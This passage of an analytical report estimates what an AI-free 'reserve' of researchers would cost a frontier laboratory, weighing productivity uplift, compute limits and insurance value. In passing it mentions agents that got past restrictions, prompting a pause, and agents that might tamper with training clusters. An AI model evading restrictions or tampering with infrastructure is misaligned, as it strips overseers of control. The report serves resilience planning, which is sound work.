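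Economists expect employers to pay more for unattractive jobs, such as night shifts or dangerous work, and call the extra pay a compensating differential. AI-free research might need one, mainly because it would look slow. In the third quarter of 2026, the average Anthropic engineer contributed 45 times as much code per day as in 2024, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. A reserve member working at the 2024 pace would contribute about 2% as much code as the average colleague. Quantity of code is a poor measure of research, and engineers already had some help from AI in 2024, but a manager comparing two people for promotion would surely notice the difference.

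The work could also hurt people's prospects elsewhere. Employers want staff who can direct AI agents, and the best methods change every few months, so someone who spent a year away from the tools would have to catch up. The ability to work unaided would be useful to any laboratory that lost its AI tools, but few employers are likely to pay extra for it until that happens. Some people also dislike working without AI, enough that some software developers have declined paid work that ruled it out.

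The size of the premium needed is unknown, but it could be close to zero for a small unit, because the laboratory has to satisfy only the people it recruits. A few of Anthropic's engineers already choose to work without Claude at times. If 50 of 1,000 researchers would enjoy the work, or find it no worse than their present jobs, they may need no extra pay. A scheme for all researchers would include some who hate the work, so the laboratory would have to either compensate them or make the practice an ordinary duty of the job.

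The cost of the premium depends as much on how the laboratory pays it as on its size. For example, a 10% premium for 50 full-time posts at $1.5 million each costs $7.5 million a year. If 500 people on the same pay each spend a tenth of their time on unassisted practice, a 10% premium for those hours also costs $7.5 million. But if they expect the premium on all their pay, it costs $75 million, as much as hiring 50 more people. The premium is an added cost even when it goes to existing staff, because the laboratory would not otherwise have paid it.

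Money may also be a weak incentive for the people managers would most want in a reserve. Staff who know a laboratory's older systems have usually been there longest, and at Anthropic many of them are now rich. The Business Times reports that Sacra, a research firm, estimated before the share sale that about 2,800 current and former employees could each hold at least $1 million in vested equity. An extra $150,000 a year would mean little to someone with tens of millions. Promoting reserve members by a separate standard, or keeping postings to three months so that nobody falls far behind, might work better and would cost less than a permanent pay rise.

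### Fifty extra hires

Fifty extra hires at $1.5 million each cost $75 million a year, before deducting the value of their work. If the split followed Anthropic's, about $27 million of that would be salaries, benefits and other non-stock costs, and the rest would be stock. Issuing stock uses no cash, but it is still a cost because it reduces existing shareholders' stake in the company.

Anthropic is the obvious company to compare this with, although it has not said it plans a reserve. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) gives its revenue for the third quarter of 2026 as $16.956 billion. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* puts its computing and infrastructure spending that quarter at about $10 billion. Multiplying these figures and the recorded personnel cost by four gives annual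 rates of about $67.8 billion in revenue, $40 billion in computing and $6.8 billion in pay. The table compares these rates with 50 extra hires at the central and high figures, and with an outside pool at public-institute pay. The annual rates and the comparisons are illustrative.

| 50 full-time people | Annual cost | Share of revenue | Share of recorded pay | Share of computing spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
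| Extra hires at $1.5 million each | $75 million | 0.11% | 1.1% | 0.19% |
| Extra hires at $3.5 million each | $175 million | 0.26% | 2.6% | 0.44% |
| Outside pool at $300,000 each | $15 million | 0.02% | 0.2% | 0.04% |

The 2.6% is too high, because the $3.5 million includes an allowance for restricted stock that recorded pay leaves out. Pay would be a minor expense for a company of this size. At the central figure, Anthropic's revenue would cover the year's cost in about ten hours. In the third quarter, Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on computing power rented at short notice, enough to pay the same 50 people for more than 60 years.

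A younger or poorer laboratory would find a reserve much harder to afford. Anthropic's 2023 revenue was $41 million, just over half the cost of the 50 hires, and its personnel costs that year were more than double its revenue. In the first nine months of 2026, personnel costs were about 15% of revenue. Anthropic can now afford a reserve because its revenue has grown much faster than its personnel costs, but that could reverse if revenue fell.

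### An outside pool at public-institute pay

Fifty full-time outsiders at $300,000 each would cost $15 million a year, $60 million less than the laboratory's own hires. Two hundred academics and institute staff who each gave a quarter of their time would cost the same and spread the knowledge more widely. The laboratory would again deduct the value of any research the outsiders did for it.

The $15 million is based on public-sector pay and is probably a minimum, because many people who could work at a frontier laboratory would reasonably ask for more to do a frontier laboratory's work. At $600,000 each, the pool would cost $30 million, still less than half what employees would cost. The laboratory would also have to vet outsiders, give them secure access and take its own engineers off other work to teach them the codebase. If even 10 engineers spent half their time teaching, the laboratory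 would lose five person-years of AI-assisted research a year.

Keeping 50 outsiders on retainer for a tenth of their time would cost even less, $1.5 million a year at the public rate. Each would work about two days a month, which may be enough to keep up a skill they already have but leaves little time to learn the codebase.

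## What research output is given up

When existing staff work without AI, the amount of research a laboratory loses depends on uplift (u), a researcher's output with AI divided by their output without it. If u is 2, AI doubles the researcher's output.

### Two measures of the same loss

Suppose that N researchers work without AI for a share f of their time. The unit is the researcher-year, which is what one practised researcher produces in a year without AI. In their AI-free time they produce N·f researcher-years, and with AI they would have produced N·f·u. The forgone output is the difference:

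N·f·u − N·f = N·f·(u − 1)

Dividing this by what they would have produced with AI gives the loss as a share:

N·f·(u − 1) ÷ (N·f·u) = 1 − 1/u

The number of researcher-years forgone grows without limit as u rises. Fifty people working full-time without AI forgo 50 researcher-years annually at u = 2 and 4,950 at u = 100. The share they forgo of the output they would have produced with AI rises from 50% to 99% and can never reach 100%. If the reserve's members would be as productive as their colleagues when using AI, the laboratory therefore loses a smaller share of its output than the share of research time it sets aside.

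Estimating the value of the missing research requires the number of researcher-years lost. The share of output lost is a better guide to how far the laboratory falls behind, because when AI makes people 100 times as productive, the colleagues who kept their tools also produce 100 times as much.

The table applies both measures to a laboratory with 2,000 researchers. In one scheme, 50 of them never use AI tools, which takes up 2.5% of research time. In the other, everyone works without AI for 10% of the time. These percentages are the ends of the range adopted earlier. The delay is calculated by assuming that progress is proportional to research labour, so losing 1% of that labour delays progress by 3.65 days a year. All the figures are illustrative.

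| Uplift (u) | 50 people: researcher-years forgone | 50 people: share of output | 50 people: delay per year | 10% of all time: researcher-years forgone | 10% of all time: share of output | 10% of all time: delay per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 25 | 0.8% | 3 days | 100 | 3.3% | 12 days |
| 2 | 50 | 1.25% | 5 days | 200 | 5% | 18 days |
| 5 | 200 | 2% | 7 days | 800 | 8% | 29 days |
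| 10 | 450 | 2.25% | 8 days | 1,800 | 9% | 33 days |

However large u becomes, the 50-person unit delays research by at most about nine days a year (2.5% of 365), and the scheme for everyone by at most about 37. As u rises from 2 to 10, the forgone researcher-years increase ninefold, but the unit's delay rises only from five days to eight. The available estimates of u are very rough, but they are good enough for a manager who mainly cares about delay.

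### What METR's trials found

AI seemed to slow some programmers down in a trial that METR ran from February to June 2025. The 16 experienced open-source developers could use AI on a randomly chosen part of their tasks, and those tasks took 19% longer, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% (METR, 2026). That is an uplift of about 0.84, so an AI-free reserve would have increased output. The tools have changed so much since then that the result is out of date.

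The update describes a second trial, which began in August 2025. Ten developers from the first trial and 47 new ones supplied more than 800 tasks from 143 code repositories. Each developer described a task before learning whether they could use AI for it, then recorded how long it took. AI reduced the time by an estimated 18% for the returning developers (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% for the new ones (from 15% less to 9% more). These estimates correspond to uplifts of about 1.2 and 1.04, but both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference.

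METR considers these estimates unreliable and probably too low. More developers than before declined to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting issues that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours by hand, so some tasks with u of about 10 were missing from the trial. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people more reluctant. Some developers left tasks unfinished when they had to do them without AI, and one finished none of them. Others worked on something else while an agent ran and found it hard to say how long a task had taken.

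METR did repeat its study, but the people and tasks that gain most from AI were disproportionately missing from it. The Next Web's *Developers won't work without AI anymore* (2026) overstates this by reporting that METR could not repeat the study because developers refused to work without AI.

A laboratory could get a better estimate, because it can make AI-free work part of someone's job. If it chose people by lot for a three-month rotation without AI, comparing them with their colleagues would measure u fairly directly. METR has considered assigning whole developers instead of single tasks, but expects that this would worsen the problem of refusals. The laboratory would also have to allow for rustiness, since someone who has not programmed unaided for a year may be slow at first, making u look higher than it is for a practised member of the reserve.

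### What people report and what company records show

Surveys avoid the problem of refusals but depend on people's judgement of their own work. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including 71 researchers and 87 software engineers. In one question, which is close to the definition of u, METR asked how many copies of the respondent, all without AI, the team would have to hire as a replacement. The median answers to three questions about the value of respondents' work ranged from 1.4 to 2, while the median answer to a question about speed was 3. METR had expected this gap because people use AI for jobs it does quickly but that matter little, such as building an interactive dashboard nobody would have built by hand.

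Even the answers about value may be too high. METR's own staff, who know about the 2025 trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions about value. METR could check public work by two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated. Only about 2% of recipients replied to METR's emails, so enthusiasts may also be over-represented.

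*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) used company records rather than self-reports to follow 802 developers at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told engineers to double their output with AI within a year. The official measure was the number of pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code that normally go through review before being merged.

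Pull requests per active developer rose 2.09-fold, from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Some of that rise may have come from company-wide changes, so He and colleagues compared each developer with their own earlier record and with other developers in the same months whose AI use had not changed. Their main estimate was a 1.46-fold increase. Two other methods, which compare people who adopted AI only with those who had not yet done so, found average gains of roughly 14% and 18%. Neither result is significant at the usual 5% level, though both methods probably understate an effect that grows with use. The company did not limit spending on AI tools, so He and colleagues treat their results as an upper bound for the industry. A frontier laboratory could still see larger gains, because it has better models and staff who build them.

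Adopting AI raised the developers' output by 44% in repositories created since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, though the 12% was not clearly different from zero. If laboratories show the same pattern, unassisted practice gives up the least output on old code. That would suit a reserve well, since its members may have to repair old systems in a withdrawal. However, the newer repositories also used more modern technology, so age may not explain the difference.

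The formula N·f·(u − 1) leaves out any output lost after the AI-free period ends. In the records, the gain grew with experience of the tools, from 1.51 times after three months to 1.99 times after nine. Somebody who gives up AI for three months may come back less skilled at using it, and their output would then stay lower for a while. This matters for a rotation, but much less for a permanent unit. He and colleagues warn that the link between use and output could partly run the other way, because productive people also use the tools more.

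### Why more code does not mean as much more research

The same AI tools can give very different values of u, depending on what one counts. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and matched those who adopted AI with similar developers from a year earlier. The table gives their estimates of the effect of adopting all three kinds of tool they studied: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a programmer and agents that work alone. The last column, which applies 1 − 1/u, is illustrative.

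| What is counted | Output relative to no AI | Share lost by working without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times | 94% |
| Commits | 2.8 times | 64% |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times | 33% |
| Releases | 1.3 times | 23% |

The gain shrinks because people still have to review, combine and release the code. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human work that follows. The elasticity measures how easily one input can replace another. A value below 1 means the inputs are complements, so a great deal more of one is little use without more of the other. In the main app stores, the number of new apps rose, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not.

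Research has even more steps that are not coding. Someone has to choose a question, design an experiment, wait for it to run and decide whether to believe the result. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR who was giving a personal view, estimated how much a rise in code output increases research. In the simplest version, research output is

Y = (code)^β × (other work)^(1 − β),

where β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. Anthropic had reported that its contributors were merging 8 times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. If they used to spend half their time coding, and AI has not helped with anything else, u is the square root of 8, or 2.83. Allowing for AI to speed up routine code more than important code lowers this to between 2.3 and 2.7. Kwa's central estimate is 2.5.

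The uplift could be lower still, because AI may write more lines to do the same job. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as much code on a task when they could use AI. Kwa applies a mid-range correction for this and gets an uplift of about 2. People also write programs they hardly need because writing them has become easy or because they enjoy it. But AI surely helps with some non-coding work too, which would raise the uplift.

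By the third quarter of 2026 code output had risen to 45 times its earlier level, which gives an uplift of 6.7, but this estimate is much less reliable than the earlier one. At 8 times as much code, Kwa's result hardly depends on whether coding and other research work are substitutes or complements, since changing the elasticity from 0.5 to 2 only moves u from 2.75 to 2.91. At 45 times, an illustrative calculation with the same equations gives anything from 3.7 to 12.2. By late 2026 code output was no longer a good way to estimate u, even if every line was useful.

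### Whether AI has doubled Anthropic's pace

One way to avoid the problem is to measure how quickly the models improve instead of looking at code. Anthropic's threshold for "dramatic acceleration" is the point where AI speeds up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one. In July 2026, Anthropic judged that its model Claude Opus 5 had not crossed this threshold and was not close to replacing its researchers. It took the same view of its models in a risk report in August. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

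METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR found scores on a combined benchmark had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports METR's best guess that the overall pace had doubled, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

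Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted many of METR's conclusions but wrote that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. He promised a separate report of the company's own analysis.

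Doubling the pace of research requires u to be more than 2, because progress also depends on computing power. Kwa cites a rule of thumb from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, that research speed is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Under this rule, AI has to multiply each researcher's output by about 3.5 to double the pace. As an illustration, if AI caused 80% of the acceleration from 1 to 1.9, it multiplied the pace by about 1.7, so u rose by a factor of roughly 2.7. The total uplift should be higher, since Anthropic's researchers already used AI before October 2025.

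Anthropic's staff put the figure much higher. In informal polls and interviews, those using the company's best internal model said on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. In August 2025 staff had reported a gain of 50%, so by their own account u has risen about eightfold. Under Greenblatt's rule, that would have made research 3.1 times as fast, slightly above METR's range. The figure of 12 is probably too high, even though not everybody uses the best model and the rule is only approximate.

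For a frontier laboratory in late 2026, an uplift of 2 to 5 seems a reasonable working range, with 10 as a high case. This judgement gives most weight to the evidence from inside Anthropic. At an uplift of 2 to 5, the 50-person unit would cause a delay of five to seven days a year, before allowing for computing power.

### How scarce computing power reduces the loss

Researchers at a laboratory compete for chips to run experiments. When some of them slow down, others can use the chips, so losing 1% of research labour reduces progress by less than 1%. Under Greenblatt's rule, losing 2.5% of labour reduces progress by about 1.4%, and the unit's maximum delay falls from nine days to five. For the scheme that takes 10% of everyone's time, the maximum delay falls from 37 days to 21.

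The rule treats labour's contribution as fixed. In practice it may change as AI adds more and more labour to the same stock of chips, and the elasticity of substitution determines in which direction. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, write research effort as

F = [γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ,

where K is research computing power, L is research labour, γ is the weight on computing power and σ is the elasticity. To estimate σ, they assembled 27 annual observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, covering 2014 to 2024. Wages rose over that period relative to the price of computing. If laboratories responded by buying much more computing power per employee, the two are probably good substitutes.

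On this reading, σ is 2.58. But frontier models grew so much that a useful experiment needed far more computing power by the end of the period. Whitfill and Wu therefore tried a second model based on the number of near-frontier experiments a laboratory could run. It gave a σ of −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers add nothing unless they can also run more experiments.

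The table gives illustrative figures for what this disagreement means for a reserve when u is 5. They assume that before AI, a 1% change in labour changed progress by about 0.55%, and that AI then multiplied labour by five while computing power stayed the same.

| How labour and computing power combine | 50 people: delay per year | 10% of all time: delay per year |
|---|---|---|
| Progress proportional to labour | 7.3 days | 29 days |
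| Substitutes (σ = 2.58) | 5.6 days | 22 days |
| Greenblatt's rule (σ = 1) | 4.0 days | 16 days |
| Complements (σ = 0.5) | 1.5 days | 6 days |
| Perfect complements (σ near 0) | almost none | almost none |

If labour and computing power are complements, a laboratory whose AI tools have multiplied its labour has too few chips to use all of its people's time, so it can spare some of that time with little delay to its research. If the two are substitutes, labour matters more as it becomes more productive, and the delay is closer to the simple estimate.

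Whitfill and Wu do not claim to know which model is right, and their data are thin. They assumed that every laboratory, in every year, spent a third as much computing power on research as on training. Their staff numbers include people who do no research. When they calculated the price of computing differently, the higher estimate of σ fell to 0.89, just within the range for complements. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) acknowledges that experiments could strongly complement research labour, but leaves this bottleneck out of its model.

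METR's assessment of Anthropic is evidence against the most extreme case, in which labour and experiments are perfect complements. In that case, AI could hardly have sped up the company's research without a faster increase in computing power. According to The Indian Express, METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop further acceleration. This evidence is only suggestive, because training compute is not the same as the computing power available for experiments. For the 50-person unit at u = 5, four or five days a year is a sensible middle estimate, and nine is still the upper limit.

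### If each researcher directs many agents

The calculation so far has treated AI as a way to make a person faster. Critics of a reserve could reply that this is already out of date, because a researcher who directs a hundred agents is more like the head of a department, and making that person write code by hand stops the whole department's work. At u = 100, the 50-person unit would forgo 4,950 researcher-years to produce 50, which is more than all 2,000 researchers could do unaided in two years.

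The arithmetic is correct, but the delay is still at most nine days, because the other 1,950 researchers also have a hundred agents each. It may be shorter, because the 50 people's agents can keep running on the same computing power. If colleagues can also direct those agents, the laboratory loses only the judgement of the people who left.

Colleagues may not have the attention to spare. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the number of pull requests grew 3.1 times while the number of reviewers grew 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment from about 39% to 21%. If people at a laboratory are as stretched, taking 50 of them away from their agents might not reduce output much. The remaining staff would supervise more agents less carefully, which would reduce safety rather than speed.

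The laboratory could also lose more than nine days if the reserve is badly designed. The nine-day ceiling is based on the assumption that nobody waits for the reserve's members. If AI-assisted colleagues can't continue until an unaided researcher finishes a component, the whole team slows down. Avoiding these delays conflicts with the reserve's need to practise on the laboratory's main codebase. The ceiling is also based on members having average output. If the laboratory chose 50 researchers who accounted for 10% of its output, it could lose up to 37 days.

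Reviewing code by hand may be a good compromise. It exposes reserve members to current systems, and their time is useful even though they work slowly, because AI-written code has made human review scarce. They should do it in addition to the normal checks, so that nobody has to wait for them. The benefit is uncertain, because He et al. found that as human review declined, the share of changes that developers later had to undo did not rise. Review alone would also not maintain the skill of taking a problem from idea to result.

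If agents eventually need no direction at all, the laboratory would give up even less output by having the 50 people practise, because research would continue at nearly the same pace whatever they did. Anthropic had not reached that point in October 2026. METR found that people still controlled the research and used AI mainly as an assistant, though it saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

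### Whether the delay compounds

A small slowdown need not compound into a long delay, even though AI now helps to build better AI. Suppose that the speed of progress depends on how good the technology already is, and that the reserve reduces that speed by 2.5% at every stage. Each stage then takes about 2.6% longer, however strongly AI feeds back into its own development, so a milestone three years away arrives about 28 days late. New chips that arrive on a fixed date would shorten the delay a little, because their arrival does not depend on the laboratory's own research.

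A day of delay gives up more progress in capability as research speeds up. If research goes twice as fast as it did a year ago, nine days of work now produce as much progress as 18 did then. How much that loss matters to a laboratory depends on how far ahead of its rivals it is.

Anthropic has accepted longer delays for the sake of safety. In November 2026 it postponed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks (42 days) to improve security and alignment, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Six weeks is nearly five times the longest delay the 50-person unit could cause in a year. The comparison is imperfect, because researchers can do other work while pretraining waits, and a reserve causes its delay every year. Taking 10% of everyone's time would be a much bigger commitment than the unit, delaying research at u = 5 by 16 days a year under Greenblatt's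 rule, or by 29 if progress is proportional to labour.

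## Whether the reserve is worth its cost

A reserve works like insurance. The laboratory gives up some research every year, and in return it loses less if it ever has to stop using AI.

Let p be the yearly chance of a withdrawal and d its length in years. Let G be the amount by which the reserve raises the whole laboratory's unassisted output during a withdrawal, counted in practised researchers. The reserve pays for itself in research output when

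p·d·G ≥ N·f·(u − 1)

The left side is the research the reserve saves in an average year, and the right side is the forgone output from the previous section.

Suppose 50 people never use AI, the uplift is 2, and there is a 20% chance each year of a three-month withdrawal. The laboratory forgoes 50 researcher-years annually, and p·d is 0.05, so G has to reach 1,000. This means that during a withdrawal the reserve must add as much output as 1,000 practised researchers working unaided, but its own members can add at most 50. With one withdrawal every five years, the laboratory gives up 250 researcher-years between withdrawals and gets back 12.5, or 5%, from the members' own work.

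The reserve's own research therefore can't justify keeping it. Any case for a reserve has to rest on the work it enables other staff to do, on longer or more likely withdrawals of AI tools, or on benefits outside the laboratory.

### How each input changes the result

The table changes one input of the example at a time. All the figures are illustrative.

| Input changed | Gain needed across the laboratory (G) |
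|---|---|
| None | 1,000 |
| Uplift of 5 instead of 2 | 4,000 |
| Uplift of 10 | 9,000 |
| Yearly chance of 5% instead of 20% | 4,000 |
| Yearly chance of 50% | 400 |
| Withdrawal of 11 days instead of three months | 8,300 |
| Withdrawal of a year | 250 |
| Reserve of 10 people instead of 50 | 200 |

A laboratory with 2,000 researchers can gain at most 2,000 researchers' worth of unassisted output from the reserve, and only if nobody could do anything without it. Several of these rows require more than that. At an uplift of 5, within the working range for late 2026, a three-month withdrawal every five years is not enough to justify the reserve. Scarce computing power reduces the forgone output by a third to nearly a half on the earlier estimates, but G would still have to exceed 2,000.

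OpenAI's pause in September 2026 lasted eleven days. Even if a full withdrawal of that length happened every year, G would have to be about 1,700. A smaller reserve has a lower threshold to meet but also does less, and each member still has to add 20 researchers' worth of output.

Hiring helps more. In the earlier pay example, where u was 3, hiring 50 extra researchers cost a quarter as much as moving 50 existing ones, which lowered the required G from 2,000 to 500.

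Better AI could raise or lower p. Singh and colleagues note that a firm calls on its human fallback less often as AI becomes more reliable, which weakens the reason to pay for one. But they define reliability as the chance that the AI does its job, which doesn't cover pauses like OpenAI's. Those followed incidents in which very capable agents got past restrictions, and that risk may grow as models improve.

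A reserve that doesn't break even on average may still be worth keeping. Homeowners pay insurers more than they expect to get back, because a fire could ruin them. A laboratory could reason the same way about a withdrawal of AI tools long enough to threaten its survival, though hardly about a few slow weeks.

### What happened when people lost their tools

The value of G depends on how badly staff would work without AI, and there is little direct evidence on this. The best evidence is still Kreitmeir and Raschky's study of Italy's ChatGPT ban. Its first version, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), found that Italian GitHub users' output fell by around 50% in the first two business days of the ban. The later version, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), found that the effect shrank over the following days. *Beyond Code* (2025)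 summarises the study as finding no significant overall change in the quantity or quality of work. Some users may have got round the ban, which laboratory staff could not do in a real withdrawal.

Ordinary outages are too short to matter much. Built In's *What the ChatGPT Outage Reveals About How Workers Use It* reports that ChatGPT went down for 10 hours in June 2025. The example above assumes about 18 days of withdrawal in an average year, or roughly 44 such outages.

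Studies of outages have also looked mostly at people's feelings. *AI Downtime as Digital Disruption*, a working paper, analyses Reddit discussions of ChatGPT's December 2024 outage. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026) followed 10 knowledge workers through four days without language models. They found gaps in their workflow, though working unaided revived some of their professional values. Neither study gives a figure for lost output that a laboratory could use.

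A 2026 article in NYU Tandon's *Research News*, "What Happens at Work When the AI Goes Away?", describes *AI Resilient Future of Work*, a paper by Vedant Das Swain and Koustuv Saha that proposes a way to plan for losing AI. Planners choose a workplace, an event that removes the AI and an aftermath. In one of the paper's examples, all fictional, an elder-care home can no longer afford the AI system that runs its care planning and schedules, and its staff struggle to recover knowledge that used to be spread across spreadsheets, handwritten logs and colleagues. The paper measures no effects, so it can't be used to estimate G, but its method would suit a laboratory planning a drill.

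A drill would probably sacrifice less research than any other way of getting the missing figure. Taking AI away from 100 randomly chosen researchers for two weeks would lose about 4 researcher-years of work at an uplift of 2 and 15 at an uplift of 5. The 50-person reserve loses 50 and 200 a year at the same uplifts. The drill would show how far output falls and whether it starts to recover.

### If skill returns quickly

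The faster staff recover on their own, the less output a reserve can add. Suppose 2,000 researchers begin a withdrawal at half their practised output, as the Italians did on the first estimate, and improve steadily until they reach it. The table shows the most that any reserve could add, which would require removing the whole shortfall from the first day.

| Time to regain full skill | Largest possible G, three-month withdrawal (1,000 needed) | Largest possible G, one-year withdrawal (250 needed) |
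|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 167 | 42 |
| 3 months | 500 | 125 |
| 12 months | 875 | 500 |

In the three-month case, the reserve does not break even, even if it works perfectly. In the one-year case, it breaks even only if relearning takes at least six months. The Norwegian doctors described earlier showed no lasting loss, so experienced people probably would not take that long to relearn.

The fall may be smaller than half. In a reading test by Liu and colleagues, people who had just lost their AI assistant solved 76% of the problems, compared with 89% for people who had never had one. But the fall could be larger than half for staff whose agents write nearly all their code.

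A group may also find it harder to return to working without AI than its members would individually. *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (Lambiotte, 2026) models people who gain skill by working unaided, lose it by relying on AI, and tend to copy colleagues who are doing better. Someone who gives up AI does badly at first, so few others follow. In one version of the model, a lone non-user can lead the others to give up AI only if the value of AI-assisted work falls below about 32% of that of an expert's unaided work. Doubling the speed of relearning raises this threshold to 49%, so people go back sooner. The speed of forgetting does not affect the threshold.

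Lambiotte's trap matters more when a laboratory is deciding whether to stay off a tool it has begun to doubt than in a forced withdrawal, when nobody has a choice. His result still suggests spending money on faster relearning. Good documentation and a tested retraining course might achieve much of what a reserve does, and would cost far less than 50 full-time people.

### The cost of rebuilding a lost skill

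The US Navy faced a similar choice in the 2000s. It had always had a new nuclear submarine design under way, but it was about to go several years without one. It asked RAND, a nonprofit research organisation, whether its two submarine shipyards should keep more designers than they had work for, or let the extra designers go and rebuild the workforce later.

RAND simulated a new submarine design project that would start in 2014, last 15 years and take about 35 million hours of work. If the Electric Boat shipyard let its designers go, the project would take about three years longer. Keeping about 800 designers and engineers would avoid the delay and cost about 10% less, even counting their pay during the gap before the project. The other yard, Newport News, would do best to keep 1,050, which would save 36%.

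The savings depended on the length of the gap. When RAND varied the workload by 30% in either direction, Electric Boat's estimated savings ranged from zero to 14% with a 2009 start, and from 28% to 31% with a 2018 start. RAND warned that these were not budget-quality estimates. It also based its assumptions about the workforce on data from the two shipyards, which stood to receive the money.

The Navy's own staff had some of the skills. Schank, Arena and colleagues (2007), in *Sustaining the Ability to Design Nuclear Submarines*, a summary of the same research, recommended spending $30 million to $35 million a year on extra designers at one naval research centre. But they thought it would be hard to find work that kept these designers in practice. They preferred that the Navy start the next submarine early and spread its design over 20 years, which would give the designers a real project.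 RAND estimated that this would save a further 17% at Electric Boat and 22% at Newport News. A laboratory could likewise give its reserve work that it needs done anyway, such as reviewing code.

The Navy had a much stronger case for keeping a reserve than a laboratory does. It was almost certain to need another submarine, and a saving of 10% would not have justified keeping surplus designers if there had been much doubt about the project going ahead. A laboratory may never face a full withdrawal of its AI tools. The designers also had little else to do, whereas researchers in a laboratory's reserve could be doing AI-assisted research. But a laboratory would have less time to rebuild lost skills, because it may have only days to trace a fault, while a submarine project lasts 15 years.

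Britain let such a gap open when it took a long break from submarine design before awarding the Astute-class contract in March 1997. By 2009 the programme was nearly five years late and about 50% over budget. RAND's *Learning from Experience, Volume III*, a review the Ministry of Defence later requested, concluded that the ministry and its contractors had both greatly underestimated the effect of the gap. Scott's *UK submarine production faces uphill climb* describes lost knowledge and skills affecting everything from design to commissioning.

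The gap was only one cause. RAND's earlier study, *Sustaining Design and Production Resources*, found that the ministry had cut its own design and management staff to save money, and that inefficient production and stricter nuclear oversight had then raised costs. Britain also recovered partly by bringing in experienced designers from Electric Boat. A laboratory might likewise bring in staff from its rivals if it alone had lost its AI tools, but if an order covered the whole industry, those staff would be just as out of practice.

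### Older models as a fallback

As noted earlier, a laboratory can usually go back to an older model, which nearly defeats the case based on research output. If an older model would be good enough in four withdrawals out of five, the yearly chance of needing unaided people falls from 20% to 4%, and the gain needed in the example rises from 1,000 to 5,000, which no laboratory with 2,000 researchers could achieve.

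The older model may not be a safe substitute, however. It may have the same fault, and it runs on the same clusters, so it is no help if staff suspect that an agent has tampered with the clusters. It may also struggle with code that a stronger model wrote.

A laboratory can guard against much of this by keeping a copy of the older model on separate hardware and regularly testing it on current code. It could also run another developer's openly published model, which is less likely to have the same fault. Both measures would probably cost less than 50 researchers. Unaided people would still be needed in the rare case that every model is withdrawn, and to decide whether the fallback model is safe to use, because another model's opinion is a poor basis for that decision. But a few skilled people could make that decision in days, so it doesn't require maintaining a whole research programme.

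### Working in code that AI wrote

The members of a reserve also need to know the code they may have to repair, and there is now too much of it for a reserve of 50 to keep up with. In late 2026, each Anthropic engineer was adding code at 45 times the 2024 rate.

The reserve would not have to cover every system if the laboratory chose carefully what its members should know. RAND advised basing the number of designers kept in each skill on future demand, the chance of losing the skill and the difficulty of rebuilding it. At a laboratory, these criteria favour knowledge of the systems that start and stop training runs, control access and monitor the agents. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) gives a similar test, under which handing a skill to AI can be harmless if the AI is reliable and the skill matters in only a few situations. By that test, a laboratory could hand over the skills needed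 for most dashboards, but not those needed for the system that shuts down a cluster.

The laboratory would then have to keep those critical systems small enough for people to understand. That would slow their development, and the cost estimates so far don't include the delay. Keeping them small might be worthwhile even without a reserve, because staff who supervise AI agents have to understand the same systems.

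### Whether fifty people are too few

If AI tools were withdrawn for three months, a reserve of 50 people would do 12.5 researcher-years of work. If AI doubles its researchers' output, a laboratory with 2,000 researchers normally does the equivalent of 1,000 researcher-years in that time. The reserve would therefore have to achieve nearly all its effect by helping others.

Teaching alone is unlikely to be enough. To reach a G of 1,000, each member would have to raise 38 colleagues from half their practised output to all of it on the first day. Mentors also get less of their own work done, a loss that RAND included in its shipyard model. A reserve might teach that many people over a year, but most of them would probably have recovered by themselves by then.

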